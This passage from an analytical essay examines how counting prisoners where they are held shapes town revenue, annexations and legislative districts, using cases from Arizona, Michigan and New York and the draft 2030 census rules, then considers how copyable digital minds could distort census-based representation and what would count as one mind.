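Arizona made it easier for towns to annex prisons in 1998 or 1999 (accounts differ). Gila Bend and Buckeye then competed for a prison that Buckeye's town manager, Joe Blanton, described as "sitting in the middle of nowhere", and Buckeye won. Huling says Buckeye expected $600 a year for each inmate and more than $10 million over the decade. Prison Legal News gives $285 per inmate and a total of $1.3 million, which implies about 4,560 prisoners. If that total is annual, it comes to $13 million over ten years. The same number of prisoners at $600 each would have brought in about $27 million over ten years, so $285 fits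 Huling's total better than $600 does.

Annexation in Arizona requires the consent of the town council and of property owners in the area. The League of Arizona Cities and Towns' *A Guide for Annexation* (2025) advises councils to weigh any extra shared revenue against the cost of serving the new area. By that measure a prison is attractive to annex, because it houses, feeds and guards its own population and sends no children to school. The inmates, whose numbers bring in the extra revenue, have no say in the decision unless they own land there.

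Florence, southeast of Phoenix, went further than Buckeye. In 2000 the census counted 17,054 people there, 11,830 of them prisoners. Shelden's *Cashing in on Crime III* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the town had extended its boundaries three times since the 1980s and had twice paid the Census Bureau for a special recount. Prisoners brought in $1.76 for every dollar Florence raised in local taxes and fees. The town built new offices, a park and a senior centre, and expected about $4 million in additional funding in 2001, or about $340 per prisoner.

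The recounts are better evidence of motive than town officials' statements. The Arizona Revised Statutes (2005) allow a town to have the Census Bureau count its population again in the fifth year after a census, and the state then uses the new figure to divide certain taxes. A recount does not itself bring jobs or utilities. Florence paid for new figures because it wanted the money that came with them. The annexations could have had other purposes, such as control over building or utilities, but the Prison Policy Initiative's *Local officials tell prisoners* concludes that the town annexed the prisons "in order to claim their population".

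Two decades later, Florence asked the Census Bureau to add 786 inmates in two state prison complexes whom the 2020 census had missed. The Copper Courier's *10,000 Residents Added to Arizona's 2020 Census Count* reports that the request succeeded. A town spokesman said each person was worth $500 to $600 in state funding, for a total of $384,000 to $460,000. At those rates, 786 people would be worth $393,000 to $472,000. The spokesman's totals match 768 people almost exactly, so somebody may have transposed two digits.

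The correction raised only the yearly estimates that governments use to distribute money, not the 2020 census count, so Florence could not have been seeking representation. The claim was not dishonest, since the men counted as Florence residents under the bureau's rules and the bureau had missed them. Phoenix and Tempe also won corrections under the programme, and most of Tempe's missing residents were university students.

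No annexation or recount in Arizona put more people in prison. Towns also gain free residents on paper through annexation. Queen Creek grew by more than 9,000 residents in the year to July 2018, and 5,277 of them came from annexing an existing community, according to Fronteras Desk's *Arizona Population Growth Numbers Tied To Annexations*.

The money could still have encouraged Florence to welcome more prisons, since each new inmate inside its boundary would raise its share. By the mid-2010s the town had nine prisons and detention centres, five of them private. Companies filled some of the beds with prisoners from elsewhere, including Washington, D.C. Welcoming prisons would be a larger response than moving a boundary, but it would raise the total number of prisoners only if the extra beds led courts or legislatures to imprison more people.

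### Coldwater, Michigan

Coldwater, Michigan, found that the prisoners who brought it revenue could also cost it money. Wagner (2011), in *MI city de-annexes prison to reduce costs*, retells a local newspaper's account that the city agreed with neighbouring Coldwater Township in 1998 to annex three state prisons on its northern edge. The annexation came before the 2000 census and brought the city more shared revenue from the state and eligibility for some additional federal funds.

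In the autumn of 2000 Coldwater's firefighters' union and its supporters won a change to the city charter that required 1.5 firefighters for every 1,000 residents. The prisons held 2,286 people, which raised the required number by 3.4, and the city would have had to hire three more firefighters. The city manager put the cost at about $56,000 a year. The state had paid the city only $29,000 in 1999, or $12.68 per prisoner. On 27 November the council voted to detach the prisons, and the township agreed to take them back.

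The city would have lost $27,000 a year by keeping the prisoners. The true loss might have been greater, because $56,000 for three firefighters comes to less than $19,000 each. Coldwater took in the prisoners when this required only a boundary change, and gave them up within about two years, once counting them brought costs as well as revenue. The prisons kept operating throughout.

*The Federalist 54* suggested that using the same count for seats and taxes would discourage states from misstating their populations. Coldwater's charter had a similar effect, though its purpose was to add firefighters, not to police the count. Coldwater reversed its annexation because each prisoner cost it about $24 and brought in only $13. Florence would have kept its prisoners under the same charter, because it received many times more for each of them.

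Ionia, another Michigan city, earned far more. Its prisons brought in nearly $1.2 million of its $3.8 million budget, according to a Detroit News report cited by Street. That is about $270 for each of the 4,401 prisoners in the 2000 census, over twenty times Coldwater's figure. Since the two cities presumably shared state revenue under the same rules, much of Ionia's money must have come from other sources, such as utility charges or taxes on prison employees, unless the $29,000 was only part of what Coldwater received.

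### Money or political power

The Prison Policy Initiative, which Wagner directs, campaigns for the census to count prisoners at their home addresses. It has long argued that the present rule matters far more for political power than for money. The group dropped its early fact sheet on funding as obsolete, and it cites Coldwater to show how little money is at stake. Its article *Prison census count costs rural county money* covers Calhoun County, Georgia, which already leaves prisoners out when it draws its own districts.

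Arizona is a hard case for this argument because annexing prisons brought towns money but little political power. The towns received hundreds of dollars a year for each prisoner, and Florence got more from its prisoners than from its own taxes and fees. But a prison's inmates count in the same state legislative district whether or not a town annexes the prison. Annexation could have given power through town council districts, but Buckeye left its prisoners out when it drew these after the 2000 census. According to the Prison Policy Initiative's *Fixing prison-based gerrymandering after the 2010 Census* (2010), the prison would otherwise have been a district by itself, with no voters. Pinal County, which includes Florence, also left prisoners out when it drew districts for its board.

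Arizona's towns accepted the extra revenue from counting prisoners but declined the extra political power. The Prison Policy Initiative's claim is mainly about harm to other people, though, and the Arizona evidence supports that part of it. If the 2020 correction gave Florence about $430,000 a year at the expense of the rest of the state, it cost each of Arizona's seven million people about six cents a year. The effect on representation was larger, because the 11,830 prisoners counted in Florence in 2000 equalled about 7 per cent of an average state legislative district. Voters in a district with that many prisoners gained voting weight at the expense of places such as Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix. Maricopa was home to 64 per cent of the state's prisoners before they were imprisoned but had only 19 per cent of its prison cells. Once the state had put prisons in a town, this shift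 happened whether or not the town wanted it or did anything to bring it about.

### Immigration detention in 2026

Florence has long had an immigration detention centre as well as prisons, and the 2020 census counted people held in such centres on census day as living there. A town could therefore profit from detainees as it does from prisoners.

Appleton may soon do so, once its empty prison becomes a detention centre. But the sale could cost the area more than $800,000 a year in local revenue, probably because the federal government does not pay property tax. That is at least twice what the town gained from the census in 2000. A town government that cared only about its budget might prefer a private owner that paid taxes over a federal owner that filled every bed.

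One town that did not choose the sale is weak evidence of why other towns want detention centres. Local officials had financial reasons to welcome them long before 2026. Barry (2010), in *Tom Barry on Border Immigrant Detention Facilities*, reports that "money for nothing" was a common answer when he asked county officials whether prison deals were wise. The phrase could refer to shared revenue, but the contracts paid fees every year, whether or not a census was near. Fees and jobs are the simpler explanation until officials now bidding for centres mention the count or time their bids to it.

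The effect of the Trump administration's census proposal on these towns would depend on which population counts states use to divide tax revenue. If Arizona used a count that excluded detainees without green cards, Florence would still have its detention centre but would lose $500 to $600 a year for each detainee excluded.

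## Legislators whose districts contain prisons

State legislators have more control over the number of prisoners than any prison town does, because they decide which crimes lead to prison and for how long, and they approve the money that keeps prisons open. Some of them also gain from the census, which counts prisoners who cannot vote as residents of their districts. These legislators have a reason to oppose shorter sentences and prison closures whatever they think about crime. But the prisons also employ their voters, and a legislator who cared only about those jobs would vote the same way.

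### What a prison adds to a district

States redraw their legislative districts after each census to keep the populations roughly equal. A district with a prison needs fewer free residents to reach the required population, so each vote there carries more weight. If prisoners make up a share *q* of a district, a free resident's vote has 1 ÷ (1 − *q*) times the weight it would have in a district of the same size without a prison.

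Prisoners made up 18 per cent of the population of one Maryland House district drawn after the 2000 census, according to Prison Legal News' *Momentum Builds to End Prison-Based Gerrymandering*. Maryland then had about 5.3 million people and 141 delegates, or about 37,600 people per delegate. A district of that size would have had about 6,800 prisoners and 30,800 other residents, and each vote would have carried 22 per cent more weight than in a district without prisoners.

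A sentencing bill would have threatened only part of this advantage. If it had cut the number of prisoners in the district by a tenth, mapmakers would have had to add about 680 free residents at the next redistricting, and the extra weight of each vote would have fallen from 22 per cent to 19. The bill would also have put about 200 jobs at risk, at Huling's average of 30 workers for every 100 inmates, and those jobs could have been lost years before the next census. If the prisons had closed, the district would have lost all of the extra voting weight and about 2,000 jobs.

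The Supreme Court allows state legislative districts to differ more in population than congressional ones (Emery and Royer 2025, *Prison Gerrymandering in the Context of One Person, One Vote*). According to Herzig (2026), in *Prison Gerrymandering Distorts Representation*, a state legislative district can typically be up to 5 per cent smaller than the ideal size. Mapmakers could have put the Maryland prisoners in a district that was already small, which would have raised the extra weight of each vote there to about 30 per cent.

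The same 6,800 prisoners would make up only 0.9 per cent of an average US House district and raise the weight of each vote there by about as much. Members of Congress also have less control than state legislators over the number of prisoners, since state prisons held nearly 1.1 million people in 2020 and federal prisons only 150,000.

Prisons distort local elections much more than state legislative elections. In 2021 the city council of Concord, New Hampshire, put both of the city's state prisons in one of its ten wards. Emery and Royer calculate that prisoners made up more than 30 per cent of the ward, so each vote there was worth 45 per cent more than elsewhere in the city. In Anamosa, Iowa, one council ward had 58 registered voters and 1,300 prisoners, and Danny Young won its seat in 2005 with two votes, according to The Washington Times (2012). But city councils do not write sentencing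 laws, so the politicians who benefit most from counting prisoners have little control over how many there are.

### The fight over New York's drug laws

Governor Nelson Rockefeller of New York signed laws in 1973 that set long mandatory sentences for selling or possessing drugs. The legislature softened them in 2004 and 2005, but the Republican majority in the state Senate resisted softening them further. Two Republicans with prisons in their districts, Dale Volker and Michael Nozzolio, chaired the Senate committees responsible for criminal law and for prisons, so they could delay a bill as well as vote against it.

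Republicans had reason to care where prisoners were counted. *Breaking the Census* reports that seven New York Senate districts drawn after the 2000 census met the minimum population only because they included prisoners. Counting those prisoners at home would have forced mapmakers to extend the seven districts, which would have altered neighbouring ones too. But New York had only about 70,000 state prisoners in 2000, less than a quarter of the average population of its 62 Senate districts, which was 306,000. That number could still matter to party leaders in a closely divided chamber, but it mattered little to any one senator.

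Volker and Nozzolio might have defended the drug laws even if their districts had contained no prisons. Volker had campaigned for years to restore the death penalty, which would not have added anyone to his district's census count. His general views on crime explain his position on sentencing at least as well as an interest in the census does.

Democrats won the Senate in November 2008, and in 2009 the legislature abolished many of the mandatory sentences while the census still credited prisoners to prison districts. In 2010 the legislature required mapmakers to count prisoners at their home addresses. Senator Elizabeth Little, a Republican whose northern district contained many prisons, led a lawsuit against the change, and a state judge upheld the new rule in 2011. The lawsuit shows that some senators valued the credit enough to sue when they were about to lose it, but not whether it had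 affected their votes on drug sentences.

### Thorpe's study of votes on sentencing

The most direct evidence about such votes comes from the political scientist Rebecca Thorpe. Her *Perverse Politics* (2015) argues that reliance on prisons in poor rural areas strengthens support for harsh punishment and makes reform harder. She recorded the location and capacity of prisons, including federal and privately run ones, in California, New York and Washington between 2000 and 2010. She then asked whether legislators from rural areas with prisons were more likely to support harsh sentences for non-violent crimes than other legislators of the same party with similar views.

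Her summary of the research, *How rural prison economies impede bipartisan efforts to end mass incarceration* (2015), gives the results for New York Democrats who voted on drug-law reform in 2007 and 2008. She used a logit model, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, here a vote against reform. She varied the number of prisons from the lowest in the data to the highest in urban, semi-rural and rural districts, holding other factors at their averages.

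Thorpe concludes that legislators from rural prison districts consistently voted to keep harsh sentences, and that some Democrats among them routinely broke with their party's leaders. Her estimates, charted as predicted values, are all significant at the 95 per cent level, so chance alone would be unlikely to produce such a pattern. Their significance does not show how many votes the prisons changed or whether those votes decided any bill.

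Democrats are the most useful group to study. Many Republicans would have opposed the reforms whatever district they represented, but Democrats who voted against them defied their party leaders. Something about the districts with prisons probably made them willing to do so.

Rural voters tend to favour long sentences, and most new prisons went to rural areas, which could explain the association without any effect of the prisons themselves. Thorpe compares legislators within parties and allows for population density, which answers part of this objection but cannot rule out other differences between rural places with prisons and those without. A town that lobbied for a prison may already have been readier to support long sentences, and once the prison opened, its guards and their families became voters there.

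The larger difficulty is that a prison brings both jobs and population. Thorpe's model measures the effect of having more prisons in a district, which cannot show which of the two a legislator wanted to protect. She names both motives, listing jobs and revenue before the census. *Perverse Politics* adds in its abstract that politicians have strong interests in protecting prisons "regardless of their actual economic impact". This does not establish that they wanted something besides prosperity. Legislators had reason to defend prison jobs even if prisons did not lower unemployment, because voters can see a guard's job, whereas researchers needed years of county data to find that unemployment had not fallen.

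### Whether mapmakers use prisons

Drawing a district line around a prison changes nobody's job, so it can be better evidence of the value of counting prisoners than a vote on sentencing. Jason Kelly, then a researcher at Princeton, studied state senate districts from the 1990 and 2000 censuses in a 2012 article, "The Strategic Use of Prisons in Partisan Gerrymandering". He investigated a method explained in The American Prospect's *Gerrymandering 101*, in which a party that controls redistricting puts prisoners in districts it is sure to win so that it can move some of its voters from those districts into neighbouring ones where the race is close.

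Suppose a party redraws district lines to move a prison with 5,000 inmates from a marginal district to a safe one. To keep the populations equal, it must move 5,000 free residents the other way. If half of them vote and 70 per cent of those support the party, the marginal district gains 1,750 votes for the party and 750 against it, a net gain of 1,000. The safe district loses those votes, but the party would have won it anyway.

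Kelly found that parties did use prisoners this way. The Wilson Quarterly (2012) reports his estimates that Democrats who took power added about 400 prisoners to each safe Democratic district, and that a party that gained control of redistricting shifted about 5,000 prisoners in total in an average state. The average state senator represented about 143,000 people in 2000, so 400 prisoners made up only 0.3 per cent of a typical district. On the assumptions above, using all 5,000 in one marginal district would have been worth about 1,000 votes, enough to decide only a close race.

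Mapmakers move district lines for many reasons, and a district may gain a prison only because it gained the surrounding land. Some cases look more deliberate. Wagner (2012) describes a finger-shaped Wyoming district that mapmakers drew to take in a prison, though he gives the campaigners' view.

Kelly's findings are good evidence that politicians valued prisoners as population. But these politicians redrew boundaries around people already in prison, much as Florence and Buckeye did when they annexed prisons. A party's interest in enlarging the prison population is also uncertain, because its rivals can use the same prisoners if they draw the next map.

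### States that count prisoners at home

A change in where prisoners are counted offers a better test. If counting prisoners in their districts led legislators to defend long sentences, those who lost that advantage should have become more willing to shorten sentences and close prisons, provided nothing else changed. According to Herzig, sixteen states have decided to count prisoners at their home addresses when drawing state legislative districts.

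| First redistricting under the new count | States | Who made the change |
|---|---|---|
| After the 2010 census | Maryland, New York | Legislature |
| After the 2020 census | California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware, Nevada, New Jersey, Virginia, Washington | Legislature |
| After the 2020 census | Montana, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island | Redistricting commission |
| After the 2030 census | Illinois, Maine, Minnesota | Legislature |

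Montana has since passed a law that will apply after 2030. The table leaves out Massachusetts, whose approach Herzig calls more complicated. Ten of the sixteen also adjust the count for congressional districts. The states that had acted by 2021 contained 47 per cent of the country's people, according to *Statewide Prison Gerrymandering Reforms in the 2021 Redistricting Cycle* (Redistricting Data Hub 2023). *Fourteen states ripe for prison gerrymandering reform* (Kajstura 2025) lists others that campaigners hope will follow, including Alaska and Florida. A Michigan bill was still pending in late November 2026, according to *Where People Call Home Should Count* (Reiter 2026).

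States differ in how they count federal prisoners and prisoners from other states, and some still count people serving life without parole as residents of the prison.

Herzig estimated how much the remaining states' maps would change. For each of eleven states, she generated 5,000 sets of lower-house districts from the ordinary census figures and another 5,000 with state prisoners counted at their estimated homes. Counting prisoners at home produced about 14 more districts with Black majorities, almost six of them in Georgia. It would also put at least one current district outside the 5 per cent limit in nine of the eleven states, and 23 of the 150 districts in Texas. Some of these would be city districts with too many people rather than prison districts with too few. Records of where prisoners lived are poor, so Herzig estimated their homes from the county that sentenced them and the racial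 makeup of its neighbourhoods.

Such studies measure how prisons shift voting power between districts. Nobody appears to have measured whether legislators changed their votes on sentencing, or whether states built fewer prisons or closed more, after the count changed.

A study of how the new count affected legislators' votes would be hard to do well. New York abolished many of its mandatory drug sentences before it changed how it counted prisoners, and both reforms followed the Democrats' victory in the Senate, so a simple comparison of votes before and after 2010 would attribute some of the election's effect to the new count. The state also closed prisons both before and after the change, and its number of prisoners had been falling since 1999. Maryland is the only other state with more than ten years' experience of the new rule. In the states that changed for the 2020 cycle, legislators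 have served under the new maps for only a few years.

A researcher could start by repeating Thorpe's analysis with recent votes, because all three of her states counted prisoners at the prison during the years she studied and have since stopped. If legislators from prison districts still opposed shorter sentences as strongly, jobs or local opinion would be the likelier explanation. If their opposition had weakened more than that of similar legislators in states that kept the old count, then counting prisoners in their districts probably mattered.

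The reforms are weaker evidence. Kajstura reports that Montana's law passed with wide support from both parties, and that after the 2020 census Democrats and Republicans held nearly equal numbers of the ten districts most inflated by prisons. Montana's legislators would probably have fought harder to keep the extra population if they had thought it was vital to rural areas.

### Local governments that gave up the credit

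Some local governments left prisoners out when drawing their districts, though no state law required it, as Buckeye did after annexing its prison. A record number of local governments did the same after the 2020 census, and most were rural communities with prisons, according to Kajstura. Virginia law had required counties with large prisons to include the inmates, so in 2012 the state Senate voted unanimously to let more counties exclude them.

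These places probably had a practical motive for excluding prisoners. When a town counts prisoners in one of its council districts, that district's voters gain voting power at the expense of the town's other voters, and the town as a whole gains nothing, so most council members lose by including the prisoners. In a state legislature, the whole region around a prison can gain at the expense of distant cities, so legislators from that region have less reason to exclude the prisoners. The choices of Buckeye and other towns therefore do not show how a state legislator from the same area would vote.

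State legislators may not regard prisoners held in their districts as constituents. In a study that Herzig cites, all 40 Indiana legislators surveyed said that a prisoner from their district held elsewhere was more truly part of their constituency than a prisoner held in their district with no other ties to it.

Courts have not settled whether a local government must leave prisoners out of the count when it draws districts. In 2016 a federal judge rejected a map for Jefferson County, Florida, in which prisoners made up almost 40 per cent of one district. That year a federal appeals court allowed Cranston, Rhode Island, to keep a ward that was about 25 per cent prisoners.

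### The 2030 census

The Census Bureau published its draft rules for 2030 on 10 September 2026. In the section on prisons, jails and juvenile facilities, the bureau says only that it will count their occupants "at the facility". Kajstura points out that the section gives no date or period for deciding who was confined there. For other people, the draft defines usual residence as the home where they spent the most time between 3 January and 1 April of the census year, according to Education Week's *Changes to Census Could Affect School Funding, Programs* (2026).

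The Census Bureau could count prisoners in their home communities instead. Its draft *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) cites a 1992 Supreme Court decision that let it count troops stationed overseas in their home states, on the ground that usual residence can include "some element of allegiance or enduring tie to a place". The draft uses allegiance to support leaving out foreigners without green cards. Herzig applies the same decision to prisoners, who serve less than three years on average and mostly go home afterwards. On that reading, a prisoner from Baltimore has a stronger claim to be counted there than at a prison in western Maryland.

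States that count prisoners at their home addresses still have to start with the bureau's figures, because they must first subtract the inmates from the prison's district. In 2020 the bureau put at least one prison or jail in the wrong place in every state, according to Kajstura. It had planned to test new ways of counting prisons at six sites in 2026, but it cut the test to two sites and dropped prisons from it.

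The rule was not final in mid-November 2026. The bureau had received nearly 150,000 comments, according to The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026), though much of the public argument was about immigrants rather than prisoners. Marcum (2026) predicted in his blog post *The Census Residency Requirements Proposed Regulation is Likely to Be Finalized* that the administration would adopt the residence rules largely unchanged, and that the next administration was more likely than Congress to reverse them.

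## What would change if digital minds were counted

No government is known to count AI systems in a census or let them vote. If one did, people who controlled digital minds, meaning minds that run on computers, could enlarge the counted population by copying them, which no planter, landlord or prison town could do. In the 1850s the South needed about 155,000 more slaves to gain one House seat. The owner of a single digital mind could copy it exactly, like any other program, as many times as his hardware allowed.

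Nobody knows whether digital minds are possible. *Can AI Be Conscious in Ohio*, a 2026 review of state legislation, reports that some experts think the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness and that a conscious system may be possible soon, while others think consciousness requires biology. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. The article cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 per cent chance that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade.

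### Legal personhood in 2026

Four states have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in April 2026. The first three bar government bodies from recognising an AI system as a legal person, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. Tennessee's law excludes AI, software, computer hardware and "any type of machine" from the meaning of "person" in the state's code, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but Legilist's *HB 3546* (2026) records no action after 21 April and does not list it as law. Lawmakers have introduced bills in seven more states.

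As far as published accounts show, the sponsors were not thinking about the census. Oklahoma's sponsor said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, and that companies should not be able to blame AI for their accidents. Ohio's sponsor cited the belief that humans are made in God's image. Washington's bill was a response to a local vote to give a river legal rights, and would deny legal status to AI, weather, atmospheric gases and astronomical objects. Tennessee's sponsors came closest to discussing political power. They mentioned candidates in Wyoming and abroad who had tried to run AI systems for public office, according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026).

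State laws against AI personhood would not settle whether a census could count digital minds, because legal personhood does not determine who is counted. Corporations are legal persons that can own property and sign contracts, but the census does not count them. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* points out that the states with laws against AI personhood have also adopted laws that treat embryos as people, but the census does not count embryos. Slaves, by contrast, counted toward House seats even though state law treated them as property.

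States decide who votes in their elections, but the federal government takes the census. If the census ever counted digital minds, those running on computers in Utah could add to the state's seats in the House while Utah law denied them any rights. Their position would resemble that of slaves under the three-fifths clause, except that digital minds might count in full.

### The argument from copying

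The best-known statement of the problem is Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), which starts from the fact that people can copy software quickly and exactly if they have the hardware. Companies would keep building hardware as long as the minds running on it earned enough to pay for it. The number of digital minds could therefore grow exponentially, and population changes that would take humans centuries could happen within a fraction of a lifetime.

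If digital minds deserved the same political standing as humans, ordinary democratic principles would entitle them to control the government once they were the great majority. They could then change taxes, welfare payments and property rights. They could reach that majority even if people created them only for their labour and not for their votes.

Shulman and Bostrom also expect that if humans could make exact duplicates of themselves, countries would amend their constitutions so that elections did not go to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". They conclude that similar limits on digital minds could be fair, since humans would accept them for themselves.

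In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, the law professor Calo (2015) described a "Copy or Vote Paradox". A machine announces that it is self-aware, and nobody can discredit the claim. Citing *Skinner v. Oklahoma*, in which the Supreme Court called procreation a basic civil right, it claims the right to copy itself. Its copies think they should count toward representation in Congress, and eventually they demand the vote. Calo argued that granting both rights would overwhelm the system of government, and asked which one we should take away. He doubted that machines would approach human intelligence in the foreseeable future. AI systems have become far more capable since then, which makes the example less remote but does not show that any system is conscious.

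In Calo's story, the copies ask for representation before voting rights, and American law would probably grant them in that order. In *Voting Rights and Reproductive Rights for Artificial Intelligences*, Stone imagines a seventeen-year-old AI that makes 250 million copies of itself to become president. The voting age delays the plan by eighteen years, but it would not delay a gain in House seats, because the census has no minimum age.

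In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) write that once someone can mass-produce minds that "reliably support any cause", society must either change the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. They also suggest that a government might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, partly to reduce the incentive to make them.

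Earlier controllers of voters could not be sure how those people would vote. Irish tenants voted against their landlords' wishes in 1826, and a secret ballot would have hidden the choices of the people bused to Rajneeshpuram. A maker who could choose a digital mind's motives might not have this problem. However, *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”*, a critical essay, imagines a Senate campaign that trains AI systems to argue for its candidate on social media. The candidate loses, but the systems go on arguing for him because that is what they learned to want. Voters made this way might stay loyal to what their maker wanted when he trained them, and they could outvote him if he changed his mind.

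Shulman and Bostrom argue that if governments paid digital minds the same basic income as humans, the cost would exhaust public funds or push the payment below what a human needs to live. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* responds that equal status does not require equal payments. Many countries pay extra benefits to disabled people, and few people consider this unfair to everyone else, so a government could pay more to humans because they cost more to keep. This is a good answer about money, but it does not carry over to elections, because disability benefits depend on need and democracies do not give extra votes to people who need more.

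### The cost of a House seat

Suppose that each digital mind needs one accelerator, the kind of chip that runs large AI models, and that renting one costs $2 an hour. The price is a round figure, since rates vary with the chip and the contract. The cost of running enough minds to fill an average House district of 761,169 people is

cost ≈ 761,169 × *a* × *p* × *h*

where *a* is the number of accelerators per mind, *p* is the hourly price of one and *h* is the number of hours each mind must run. One day costs about $36.5 million, and a year costs about $13.3 billion.

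Nobody knows how much hardware a mind would need, so the table varies that number as well as the time.

| Time each mind must run | 100 minds share one accelerator | One accelerator per mind | Ten accelerators per mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $0.37 million | $36.5 million | $365 million |
| 45 days | $16 million | $1.6 billion | $16 billion |
| 1 year | $133 million | $13.3 billion | $133 billion |
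| 10 years | $1.3 billion | $133 billion | $1.3 trillion |

The critic of the 2020 paper also complains that it gives little evidence for assuming digital minds will be cheaper to keep than humans. The table supports the complaint. At one mind per accelerator, a year costs $17,520, about what a frugal person can live on. At 100 minds per accelerator, a year costs $175 per mind.

The one-day figures assume that somebody could rent 761,169 accelerators at once for the usual price. If each drew a kilowatt, including cooling, they would need about 760 megawatts, the output of a large power station. Renting that many at once would drive up the price, and there might not be enough available. In practice only a government or a very large company that already had the accelerators could do this, and it would lose a day of their ordinary work.

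If the minds were already doing profitable work, the company would run them anyway and the seat would cost it nothing. It would be enlarging the counted group for private profit, as planters did when they bought slaves to grow cotton. Suppose the company valued a House seat at $100 million. Each mind would then contribute about $131, which is more than the $48 it costs to run a mind for a day but less than 1 per cent of the cost for a year. If the count included any mind running on census day, a company with idle machines might create minds just for the seat. If each mind had to run for a year, the $131 would change the decision only for minds that nearly paid for themselves.

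The company would also have to collect the benefit. If the minds counted but could not vote, the human voters who lived near them would choose the representative, as happens around prisons. In a district with 700,000 digital minds and 61,169 humans, each human would have more than twelve times the usual voting weight. The company could try to influence these voters, and many might work for it, but it would not control the seat. If the minds could vote and did what their maker wanted, the company would control the seat and face no free-rider problem.

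The same method can be used to estimate the cost of gaining half the seats in the House. Because the number of seats is fixed, a state would need about as many digital minds as there are people in all the states now, roughly 331 million. If each mind needed its own accelerator at $2 an hour, running them for a day would cost about $16 billion, though no market could supply that many accelerators. If each accelerator ran 100 minds, the state would need 3.3 million accelerators and would pay about $160 million.

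### Census day and the place of residence

The American census records the population as of 1 April. If the bureau counted every digital mind running that day, a controller could start the copies on 1 April and delete them on 2 April, and his state would keep the seat for a decade. Spread over ten years, the $36.5 million comes to less than $4 million a year.

Under the usual-residence rule, a controller could still raise the census count by copying digital minds on 1 April. The rule decides between two or more homes, and a mind that began running that day would have had only one. The same is true of the draft rules for 2030. The 2020 census counted babies born on 1 April, and a literal reading of the rules would treat a new copy the same way.

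A rule that counted only minds above a certain age would work better. If each mind had to have run for at least 45 of the 89 days the draft covers, from 3 January to 1 April, a seat would cost $1.6 billion. Continuous counting would be stricter still. A state would lose seats if its digital population fell, so holding a seat for the decade would cost a controller $133 billion. In elections, a residence requirement already has some of the same effect. Keeping a copy running for the 20 days that Oregon required in 1984 would cost $960, nearly three times what Rajneeshpuram's leaders spent on each person they bused in.

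A company that already had millions of minds could gain seats for a state by moving them there. If it had data centres in Virginia and Texas, it could run most of its minds in Virginia around census day and send them back afterward. Moving people is expensive and disrupts their lives, but a digital mind could cross a state line over a cable. Bostrom and Shulman think a mind could survive such a move, and that the move need not be morally objectionable if the mind consented. States would have reason to compete for data centres, as towns competed for prisons, although jobs and tax revenue already give them one.

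Governments could instead count minds at the company's headquarters or where their users live. Some states now count prisoners at the homes they had before prison, but a newly made mind has no earlier home, so any address would be partly arbitrary. Counting at headquarters would favour a few cities, while counting by users would spread the minds out in proportion to human customers and leave little to gain by moving them.

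If nobody checked, a company would not need to run any copies to raise its count. It could report a million minds while running a thousand, and a door-to-door enumerator could not find out. Bostrom and Shulman argue, mainly for reasons of safety and welfare, that society will need to be able to govern what happens on any computer that could hold a digital mind, including private ones. They suggest that an AI inspector could search a machine, report any crimes and then discard its memory of everything else. A census could use such an inspector, but the census would first need to define what counts as one mind.

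### What counts as one mind

One AI program could hold a million conversations at once on 10,000 accelerators. Nobody has shown that such a system has a mind, but if it did, there would be at least three ways to count it: by program, by accelerator or by conversation.

| Unit of counting | Number of minds | House seats at 761,169 each |
|---|---|---|
| The program | 1 | 0.000001 |
| Each accelerator | 10,000 | 0.013 |
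| Each conversation | 1,000,000 | 1.3 |

A controller who wanted more legislative seats would argue for counting each conversation as a mind, while his rivals would argue for counting each program. Delegates to the Constitutional Convention similarly disagreed about the fraction at which to count slaves based on how it would affect their states, but they agreed on what counted as one slave.

Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that an exact copy might be a new person or the same person running in a second place. In later propositions, they hold that two runs of the same conscious program contain twice as much experience as one. Two copies in pain would therefore be worse than one, but a census counts persons, not amounts of experience. They also suggest that closely related copies might share rights and responsibilities, as we hold a person responsible for what he did years ago. Copies that shared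 a reputation and property might reasonably be counted once in the census.

Copies would diverge as they gained different memories, and after ten years two of them might differ as much as identical twins. There is no obvious day on which one person becomes two. Any threshold a government chose would also give controllers a target. If the law counted copies separately once their memories differed, a company could give each one a different invented past.

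Speed raises a similar difficulty. Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could think thousands of times faster than humans on enough hardware. A controller who wanted to raise the count would instead run them slowly, dividing each machine's time among as many minds as possible. A thousand minds running at a thousandth of normal speed would cost about the same as one at normal speed but would count for a thousand times as much. They would do no more work than the one, so an employer would gain nothing by running them this way. A large number of slow or idle minds in the weeks before a census would therefore be good evidence that their owner wanted the credit.

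The government could weight each mind by how much thinking it did. Controllers would then gain nothing by slowing minds down. But a mind running a thousand times faster than a human would count as a thousand people, so political weight would depend directly on spending on hardware. The census would also need a rule for paused minds. If it counted them for the same reason it counts people who are asleep or in a coma, a controller could gain political weight by paying only to store their files.

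### Voting with false identities

Computer scientists have studied a closely related problem, in which one person votes online under several names. Vincent Conitzer's *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (2008) identifies every voting rule, including those that use chance, that treats all candidates alike and never gives anyone a reason to vote twice or to stay away. These rules can hardly respond to votes. With two candidates, the most responsive one elects a candidate who has every vote and otherwise picks the winner by coin toss.

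Suppose one candidate leads by 60 votes to 40 and the rule gives her a better than even chance of winning. At 60 votes each, the rule must give both candidates an even chance, because it treats them alike. A supporter of the trailing candidate would therefore gain by casting 20 extra votes. Removing this incentive requires a rule that gives the leader no advantage for being ahead, unless no voters oppose her.

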